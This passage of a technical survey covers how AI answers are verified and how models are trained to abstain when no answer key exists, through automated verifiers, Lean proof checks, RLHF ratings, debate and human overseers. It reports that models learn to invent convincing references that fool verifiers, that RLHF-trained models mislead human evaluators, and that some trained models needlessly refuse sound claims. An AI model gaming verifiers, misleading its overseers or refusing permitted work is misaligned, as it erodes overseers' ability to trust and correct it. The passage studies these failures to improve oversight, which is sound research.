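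The results on the unsolved questions fit this pattern. Eight models produced at least one passing answer to 144 of the 500 questions. People checked 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10, or 11%. With the pass rates above, a precision of 11% would mean that fewer than 3% of answers were right before verification. This estimate is rough because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the checked answers lean towards wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the verifier did not detect.

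The project's website suggests that human checking is a bottleneck. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page lists 88 questions with passing answers from GPT-5, the most of any model, but shows none of those answers as confirmed by humans. The total number of solved questions there is also 10.

Google researchers found a similarly low yield on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied an AI system to 700 of them and used a model to screen the solutions before experts graded them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news report on the work, the experts reached a verdict on 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct on some reading of the problem, but only 13 (6.5%) were correct on the intended one. A verifier that caught every mathematical error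 could still pass the other 50 if it accepted the wrong reading.

### Newer verifiers

Several verifiers from 2026 look for specific errors instead of judging a whole answer at once. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which a proposer splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A validator then judges each suspected error 16 times, and the error's score is the share of votes that call it real and serious. OSVerify rejects the solution if the highest score reaches a cut-off.

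The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose to simulate cases where problems are beyond the verifier's ability. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
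| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 such verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Precision is still low when valid solutions are rare. If one solution in ten is valid, the trained version's FirstProof-Eval rates mean experts would review about 4.6 passed solutions for each valid one, a precision of 22%. If one in a hundred is valid, they would review about 40. That is much less work than reading 10 or 100 solutions, but precision at τ = 0.5 is far too low to release answers unchecked. A stricter cut-off might raise precision but would reject more valid solutions. The researchers set calibration aside and chose the cut-offs using the same graded solutions they reported on. This reuse makes the results somewhat optimistic. FirstProof-Eval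 has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection.

When run on stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviewers missed. It reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent found no error, but OSVerify found one while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve passes can therefore be much weaker evidence than twelve independent checks. Liu helped to develop OSVerify, and these case studies do not measure how often it wrongly reports errors in research papers.

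A verifier can raise a false alarm when a proof leaves out an assumption that specialists take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that failed to approve a valid proof in three runs. The proof did not state its assumption that the groups in question were linear. Specialists in the area conventionally assume this, but it is not true of all such groups.

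In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) use a verifier explicitly as an abstention rule. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of small changes to what is known. Each change needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem to justify it, and separate model judges check these justifications. If the system cannot resolve an objection by repairing the answer, it declines to answer. The method is meant to expose hidden assumptions, which would appear as changes without a justification. On 95 proofs with planted errors, judges that checked proofs this way caught 90.6% of the hidden assumptions, compared with 62.5% for judges that read each proof as a whole, but they did no better on arithmetic errors.

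Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 problems from HLE-Verified (57% coverage), and 91.4% of those were right, a selective risk of 8.6%. This precision is above break-even at τ = 0.75 and just above it at τ = 0.9. The improvement over UQ's 40% is weak evidence of a better verifier, because ordinary model judges reached similar precision at the same coverage. A stronger answering model may account for much of the difference.

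Improving the answers can raise a verifier's precision as much as improving the verifier. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that submitted solutions to nine of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Expert referees judged six correct, up to minor revisions. If two-thirds of answers were correct, as in this case, even UQ's best verifier from 2025 would have a precision of about 90%, assuming its pass rates for correct and incorrect answers stayed the same.

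### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

Mathematicians sometimes gain confidence in an unproved claim because it leads to other results that hold up. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, turned this idea into a test of research solutions. A model receives the original question, a candidate solution and a related question with a known answer, and tries to answer the related question. The candidate's score is

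*U* = correct answers to related questions ÷ total attempts.

If one candidate leads to 40 correct answers in 64 attempts and another to 10, their scores are 0.63 and 0.16, and the first is more likely to be right.

One of their questions reduces to counting objects called left cells in an algebraic structure named D₈. The answer is 11,504. A plausible wrong solution makes the same reduction but counts a different kind of object, which gives 170. The answer to a related question is the corresponding number in another structure, E₇. A model that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects there too.

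Son and colleagues collected research-level problems from mathematicians, with up to two related questions for each. Each original problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four of which were correct. The researchers compared the test with using the same models as judges to score each solution from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs per solution.

| Model | AUROC as judge | AUROC with the consequence test |
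| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.714 | 0.796 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.690 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.658 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.695 | 0.714 |

Reward models, which developers train to score the quality of replies, did worse, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.68. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rated above average when used as a judge but below average when used in the consequence test. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need. Such a solution can look polished but gives a model little to use on a related problem.

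On easier competition problems, the judge did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.64. When a model can solve the related question without help, it makes little difference whether the solution is good or bad. If the related question is too hard, no solution helps. The test therefore needs related questions of moderate difficulty.

The score is also hard to use for abstention. It can rank several solutions to one question, but a score of 0.6 may mean only that the related questions were easy. Son and colleagues did not measure calibration, and about half of their candidate solutions were right, a far higher share than on most open problems. The method also needs known answers to the related questions. For an open conjecture, solved special cases could supply them, but a flawed proof may work in every solved case and fail only in the general one.

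### Letting a proof checker decide

In some fields, a program can check an answer much more reliably than a language model can. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prevent the collapse that majority-vote rewards can cause. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Other models then translate the problem and the most common final answer into Lean and look for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

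When the search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every solution 0 would teach the model nothing. JURY-RL instead uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the majority's share of all the answers. For each minority answer, let *z* be the share of the *other* minority answers that match it, and let *z̄* be the average of *z*. The rewards are

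minority answer: α(*z* − *z̄*) + *c*α²

majority answer: −*c*α + *c*α²,

where *c* is 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight answers are A, two are B, one is C and one is D. Then α is 0.5, *z* is 1/3 for each B and 0 for C and D, and *z̄* is 1/6. Each B earns about +0.086, C and D earn about −0.081 each, and each A earns −0.0025. After GRPO's usual scaling, these become about +1.46, −1.37 and −0.04. The fallback mainly rewards the second most common answer, B, and has little effect on the majority answer, A, although nothing shows that B is right. With six A's and two B's, the scaled values are −0.58 for each A and +1.73 for each B. A majority-vote reward would give the same values with the signs reversed. If all eight answers agree, every reward is 0, so the fallback cannot correct a unanimous error.

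Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and general tasks. The table shows average scores for different fallbacks.

| Reward when no proof is found | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
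| No reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| *Answer key used throughout* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

ResZero does about as well as an answer key. In the first row, if the majority answer earns 1 with or without a proof, the reward is simply a majority vote. Yet Chen and colleagues report different average scores for ordinary majority voting (32.6, 30.9 and 41.4). Either the two setups differed in some other way, or training runs with the same reward can end up 7 points apart. If runs can vary that much, the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

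Even with a proof checker, the reward was sometimes wrong. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Lean itself almost never accepts an invalid proof, but if a model mistranslates the problem, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The system also failed to confirm 12% of the correct answers. In those cases, the fallback can push the model away from a correct majority.

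JURY-RL does not teach abstention, and Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration. A developer could run the same proof check after training and release only answers with a proof. At the precision measured on the training problems, this filter would score +0.095 per answer at τ = 0.75. Filtering with the language-model judge instead would score +0.009, barely better than abstaining.

### Where formal checks work

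Formal checks work where people can state precisely what counts as a right answer, as in much of mathematics and in software with an exact specification. Running a program on test cases is a weaker check, because the program may fail on inputs that nobody tried. Historical explanations, medical advice and election forecasts have no comparable test. A program can check the calculations in them, but not whether those calculations describe the world correctly.

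In mathematics, a formal check needs no reference answer, even for a famous open problem. Epoch AI, a research group, offers a benchmark of 68 open conjectures written in Lean, based on 65 of Erdős's problems. According to Liu, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. People can trust the result without reading every line, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Whether it did was one point of dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, although that proof had passed the Lean check.

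*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, treats screening by a model, expert review and formal checking as support for different claims. A formal check shows that a proof is valid, while experts may also judge whether the result is new and answers the intended question. Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence that a claim is false. An abstention rule based on Lean can therefore be very precise, but its coverage depends on how many true answers the system can translate into Lean and prove.

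### Training against an imperfect verifier

Using an imperfect verdict as a reward can change the threshold that a model learns. Suppose a passed answer earns 1 − τ, a failed one −τ and an abstention 0. Let *r* be the chance that a right answer passes and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. Answering then earns, on average,

*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) − τ.

For UQ's strictest verifier, *r* is 0.246 and *f* is 0.055. At τ = 0.5, even an answer that is certain to be right loses 0.254 points on average, so the model should learn to abstain whatever the value of *p*. For Claude with the simple prompt, the published figures imply that *r* is about 0.91 and *f* about 0.89. At the same τ, even an answer that is certain to be wrong gains about 0.39 points on average, so the model should learn never to abstain, again regardless of *p*.

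A developer who knows *r* and *f* can fix this by replacing τ in the reward with *f* + τ(*r* − *f*). For the strict verifier at τ = 0.5, the new value is about 0.15, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when *p* exceeds 0.5. But measuring *r* and *f* requires graded answers, and the correction assumes that both rates are the same for every question and stay fixed during training.

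Training rewards the model for raising *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass. Suppose only one of eight answers passes, and it is a wrong answer with an invented reference. GRPO gives it +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, including any right answer that the verifier rejected. Repeated over many questions, this teaches the model to invent convincing references. If training doubled *f* from 5.5% to 11% and the share of right answers stayed at 13%, precision would fall from 40% to 25%, but the average reward would rise.

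Chen and colleagues' experiments show a milder effect. Models trained with a language-model judge scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on average than models trained with an answer key. Their accuracy fluctuated during training but did not collapse. Their answers also became less varied. On the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B found at least one right answer in several attempts on 54.0% of problems after training with the judge, compared with 62.5% after training with the key. However, three-quarters of the answers the judge passed were correct, so these results don't show what would happen on questions where most passed answers are wrong.

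A system can exploit a verifier's mistakes without any training if it keeps trying until an answer passes. If each wrong answer has a 5.5% chance of passing, 20 independent wrong attempts give a 68% chance of at least one pass. The rule meant to make the system abstain then makes it search for an error the verifier misses. Liu describes a similar danger in AI systems that build long proofs from smaller results, where false results that the verifier misses accumulate and can ruin the whole run.

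To limit the damage, a developer can count every attempt when estimating precision, and have experts grade a fresh sample of answers the verifier passed after training. The developer can also keep a second verifier out of training and use it only to decide what to release. This helps only if the second verifier makes different mistakes from the first, so a closely related model would be a poor choice.

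## Human overseers who may not know the answer

Developers can also have people, called *overseers*, judge a model's answers in order to train or check it. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), overseers rate or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the original model is trained to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Because the ratings replace an answer key, the model also learns overseers' preferences that are unrelated to correctness.

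### How ratings treat doubt

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared replies that human annotators had chosen with those they had rejected, and found a bias against hedges but no preference for phrases that strengthen a claim. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested favoured replies with high stated confidence.

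Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. A reward model that marks down a hedged right answer is unlikely to give "I don't know" a high score.

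Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed the part of the activity that separated the two. The versions differ only in the hedge, so this step doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where they ranked them wrongly. But the researchers chose benchmarks on which reward models do reasonably well, so the correction may work less well on questions beyond a reward model's ability.

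Training on ratings can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
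| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers. Evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training with the reward in the first row, and 65.1% after it. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

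Wen and colleagues also discouraged their evaluators from abstaining. For each program, an evaluator earned $9 for a correct verdict with 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one with 75%, and $2 for reporting 50%. Wrong verdicts earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at 100%. An evaluator with probability *p* of being right would therefore earn an average of 1 + 8*p* dollars by claiming certainty, 2 + 2*p* by claiming 75%, and 2 by reporting 50%. Someone who chose verdicts by tossing a coin would average $5 by claiming certainty. The researchers wanted definite verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidences as probabilities. Kalai and colleagues criticise the same incentive in benchmarks, and a model can't learn from ratings collected this way when it should be unsure.

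### Answers the overseer cannot check

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the overseer can check only 60 of the answers. Of the other 40, 30 are right. At a 75% chance of being right, the model should answer these questions when τ = 0.5, and it earns 30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 10 points by doing so. The developer doesn't know how many of the 40 answers are right and has to decide how to treat them in training.

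One option is to drop the 40 unchecked answers, so the model learns only from the 60 checked ones. If 54 of those are right, the model learns that its answers are right 90% of the time, and nothing in training corrects this estimate for the other 40. This is the transfer problem again, probably from easier questions to harder ones.

Counting the 40 as wrong is worse if the model can recognise this kind of question, because it then learns to abstain on all of them. That withholds 30 right answers and forfeits the 10 points. If a large enough share of answers appear to be failures, the model could also collapse into always abstaining.

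The overseer could instead accept answers that look plausible. If 36 of the 40 answers do but only 30 are right, the model learns a confidence of 90% when 75% would be correct. At τ = 0.85 it would answer all 40 questions and lose 40 × 0.10 = 4 points, when abstaining would have scored 0. At least 6 of the accepted answers must be wrong, and reinforcement learning would make the model better at producing whatever made them look plausible.

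A developer who knew the 75% figure could give every unchecked answer the average reward, 0.75 − τ. This would correct the model's average confidence but would not help it tell the 30 right answers from the 10 wrong ones. To estimate the figure, the developer would need experts with more time to grade a random sample, and UQ's slow expert review suggests that they may not be able to do this for open problems.

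Researchers often discourage overseers from saying that they can't tell. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Gemini models. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to try to avoid it and counted it as incorrect. This is reasonable for comparing raters' accuracy, but training data collected this way would include guesses that aren't marked as guesses.

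### Debate as an aid to human judges

AI assistance might let an overseer check more of the 40 answers. Researchers study this by giving judges questions that they can grade but the judges can't easily answer. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Supporters of debate hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong about half the time.

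Two recent experiments tested this with people. In both, the judge chose between two options, so guessing would give 50%.

| Study and kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

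In the first experiment, from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with reference sources to cite. Judges' final confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so judges with a single adviser would have done better by expressing no opinion. When the adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

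The second experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to 92 judges, too few to show that the final accuracy of 57.6% is better than chance.

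Carro and colleagues also tested whether filtering verdicts by the judges' confidence would improve accuracy, which amounts to letting the overseer abstain. Among judges who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts. The judges' confidence was therefore informative but too high, like the stated confidence of many models. If a developer used the filtered verdicts as training labels, a quarter of the labels would still be wrong.

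Combining several judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing.

### When the judge is a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace them with weaker models. Debate had mixed effects on model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

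When copies of one model discussed a question, judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some with false beliefs that the researchers had put in their prompts, the rates were 25.8% for right answers and 17.7% for wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only from the model that gave the answer. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers and on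 wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

The other two pairs showed no improvement. The critic in each was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without testing them. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Where debate did help, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

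Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires an answer key, so a developer would have to assume that the critic's advantage on questions with known answers carries over to open questions.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. Its weakness as a guide to abstention is that two advisers who share an error won't disagree about it.

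### Assistance where the AI is unsure

Developers can save overseers' time by sending them only the questions on which the AI is least confident. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, an AI rater judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while a majority vote of unaided people got 71.3% right. People were more accurate still when they saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Combining these assisted ratings for the low-confidence sentences with the AI's ratings for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

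When the assistant also showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, people relied on it too much. The benefit of showing only the evidence faded as raters gained practice, so a developer can't measure it once and assume it will last.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had less success on a broader set of tasks. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points, within the range of chance, on questions it got wrong, where a developer most needs an overseer.

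The studies' results may differ because their tasks did. A rater can often check a factual sentence by reading the sources, but Xu and colleagues included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which unaided people answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Explanations may not help much either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

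### Judging whether the question can be answered

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether the available information supports one. For example, an overseer can notice that *y* is undefined in a problem that requires finding *x*² + *y* without having to solve the problem. Developers could use judgements like this to reward abstention.

In the simplest case, the developer knows what information is missing from an unanswerable question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics questions, about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing, which a small verifier checked against a reference explanation. On an answerable question, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong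 one and −1 for "I don't know".

The table shows results on a test with questions from several fields. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: reason also right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
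| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the second row shows that leaving the unanswerable questions out of training would have raised accuracy on answerable ones by about 10 points. Abstain-R1 also declines one in five of the questions it could have answered from the information given.

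The reward does not teach a model to abstain on questions that are merely difficult. Let *s* be the chance that a question is answerable and *p* the chance that the model's answer is right if it is. Leaving aside points for formatting, answering earns *sp* on average. Abstaining with a correct explanation earns (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*. Abstaining therefore pays only when

*s* < 1/(2 + *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, the model should abstain only if it thinks the question has less than a 40% chance of being answerable. When a question is certainly complete, *s* is 1, and even a wild guess scores higher than the −1 for abstaining. An open conjecture is usually a complete question, so this reward would teach a model to guess at it.

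### Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

Most real evidence is incomplete in ways that are less obvious and harder to define than missing numbers. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, studied whether training can teach a model to refuse causal claims that the evidence does not support. The claims had statistical defects, such as ignoring a third factor that could explain the result, or using data only from survey respondents or surviving companies.

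The models received these claims in two forms. One asked them to evaluate whether the claim held. The other simply told them to act on the analysis, so the model had to object without an invitation. Yin compared four models with 14 billion parameters:

- Qwen2.5-14B without further training.
- A general reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with no special training on evidence.
- Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on 1,063 model replies and then 60 steps of GRPO. An automatic judge supplied the reward, with a penalty for refusing sound claims.
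- A placebo, which went through the same procedure except that the fine-tuning replies were shuffled among the prompts.

The automatic judge was unreliable. It marked 56.2% of the placebo's replies as correct, compared with 5.0% under more careful ratings. For the main results, Yin therefore had AI rate the replies in two separate sessions, showing it only the final part of each reply and not which model had written it. The ratings from the two sessions matched for all 160 replies to the instruction to act.

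To check for needless refusal, the study also included 281 sound claims. The automatic judge graded these replies.

| Model | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate | Correct refusals when told to act | Refusals of sound claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 75–85% | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 60–75% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 7.5% | 5% | 91.1% |

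The untrained model could usually spot a defect when asked to look for one, but seldom objected when told to act. Training closed this gap, and the trained model named the specific defect in each claim. The placebo model came to refuse almost everything, but the trained model did not. The reasoning model did worse than the untrained one in both settings, so general reasoning ability did not substitute for the training.

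The trained model's 100% result is less conclusive than it looks. Each model's 40 rated replies came from only eight templates, so they are not independent, but Yin's interval for the trained model, 91.2% to 100%, treats them as if they were. If replies to the same template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only eight observations, and the lower limit would be about 68%. The training questions came from the same families as the test questions, and there is no record of a check for overlap between individual items. Only five of the sound claims were deliberately held out.

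The figure for needless refusals comes from the automatic judge that had proved unreliable elsewhere. The AI raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's replies to sound claims, finding no needless refusals in one session and a single one in the other, but nobody rechecked the remaining 263. Yin did not record which models did the rating, and no human expert reviewed the results. The main result comes from the test that told models to act, which was added to the registered plan later.

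Fine-tuning alone had already reached 100%, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning with GRPO added anything. The trained model also almost never checked numbers or calculations, so it may have learned to recognise familiar kinds of defect rather than to reason. That would be useful but might not help with new kinds of defect.

The study's title refers to a domain with no formal answer, but the training still relied on known labels. The claims came with planted defects, so the right verdict on the evidence was known even though there was no formal test for it. The study replaces an answer key for the claims with an answer key for their support, which someone still has to produce, though this may be easier.

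### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a similar gap between noticing a problem and objecting to it. Their questions lacked necessary information, mostly because of a missing premise. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recognised this in its reasoning 45.3% of the time but abstained only 18.6% of the time. When it recognised the problem but still answered, it filled in the missing information with an assumption.

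Judge-Then-Solve (JTS) makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If its verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop and abstain. Training rewards the model for giving a final reply that matches its verdict and for choosing correctly between answering and abstaining.

| Model and training | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Right on complete questions |
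| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, JTS | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, JTS | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap. Qwen3-30B still failed to notice 27% of the gaps, and no rule about what to do after noticing a gap can help with those. Both models also lost 4 to 5 points of accuracy on complete questions, partly because they declined to answer 5% to 8% of them.

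The evidence for JTS is stronger in some respects than the evidence in Yin's study. Gu and colleagues tested two kinds of model on several datasets, including medical questions, although the training questions were mainly mathematical. Five human annotators examined 200 abstentions and confirmed that each identified the missing condition. But the researchers knew which questions were incomplete. They also scored answers and abstentions as Liang and colleagues did, which likewise encourages a JTS model to guess at hard questions that are complete.

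### Whether an overseer can judge the evidence

In all three studies, the developers knew which questions or claims were defective. With a real research claim, an overseer would have to decide whether it was defective without a label. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) gives some idea of how well experts agree on such decisions. Three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctoral-level training independently reviewed 280 outputs of an AI research system, judging among other things whether each study's design could support its causal conclusions. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

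If two reviewers each say "yes" to half the cases in a yes-or-no review, a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on about 83.5% of cases. If they make their errors independently, the formula for classifiers from the first section gives each reviewer an accuracy of about 91%. But reviewers trained in the same field may overlook the same flaws, which would make their true accuracy lower. They may also disagree because their values differ.

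An overseer's approval, like a verifier's, is weaker evidence that an answer is good when few answers are good. If only 10% of a model's analyses support their conclusions, and an overseer judges 91% of both good and bad ones correctly, then about 53% of the analyses the overseer approves are good, which is below τ = 0.75.

Reliability also depends on how clearly the instructions define sufficient evidence. The AI raters in Yin's study agreed perfectly on the main test but on only 100 of 150 replies in another part, because they had different standards for an acceptable reply. Overseers are also limited to the evidence they see. To notice that an analysis of a drug ignores patients' ages, they have to know that age matters, which may require some of the expertise they lack.

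Finally, whether evidence is sufficient is usually a matter of degree. No evidence available today proves who will win next year's election, so an overseer who required proof would teach a model to decline every forecast, including those it would get right nine times in ten. It would be more useful for the overseer to judge whether the evidence makes the answer's probability higher than τ. But the overseer would then have to estimate that probability, and their estimates need checking against outcomes just as the model's do.

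## Logical consistency and answers that arrive later

An election forecast has no reference answer until officials count the votes. A developer can then grade the forecast and train on the result. Until then, the developer can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, because inconsistent probabilities can't all be right, whatever the outcome.

### Betting against contradictions

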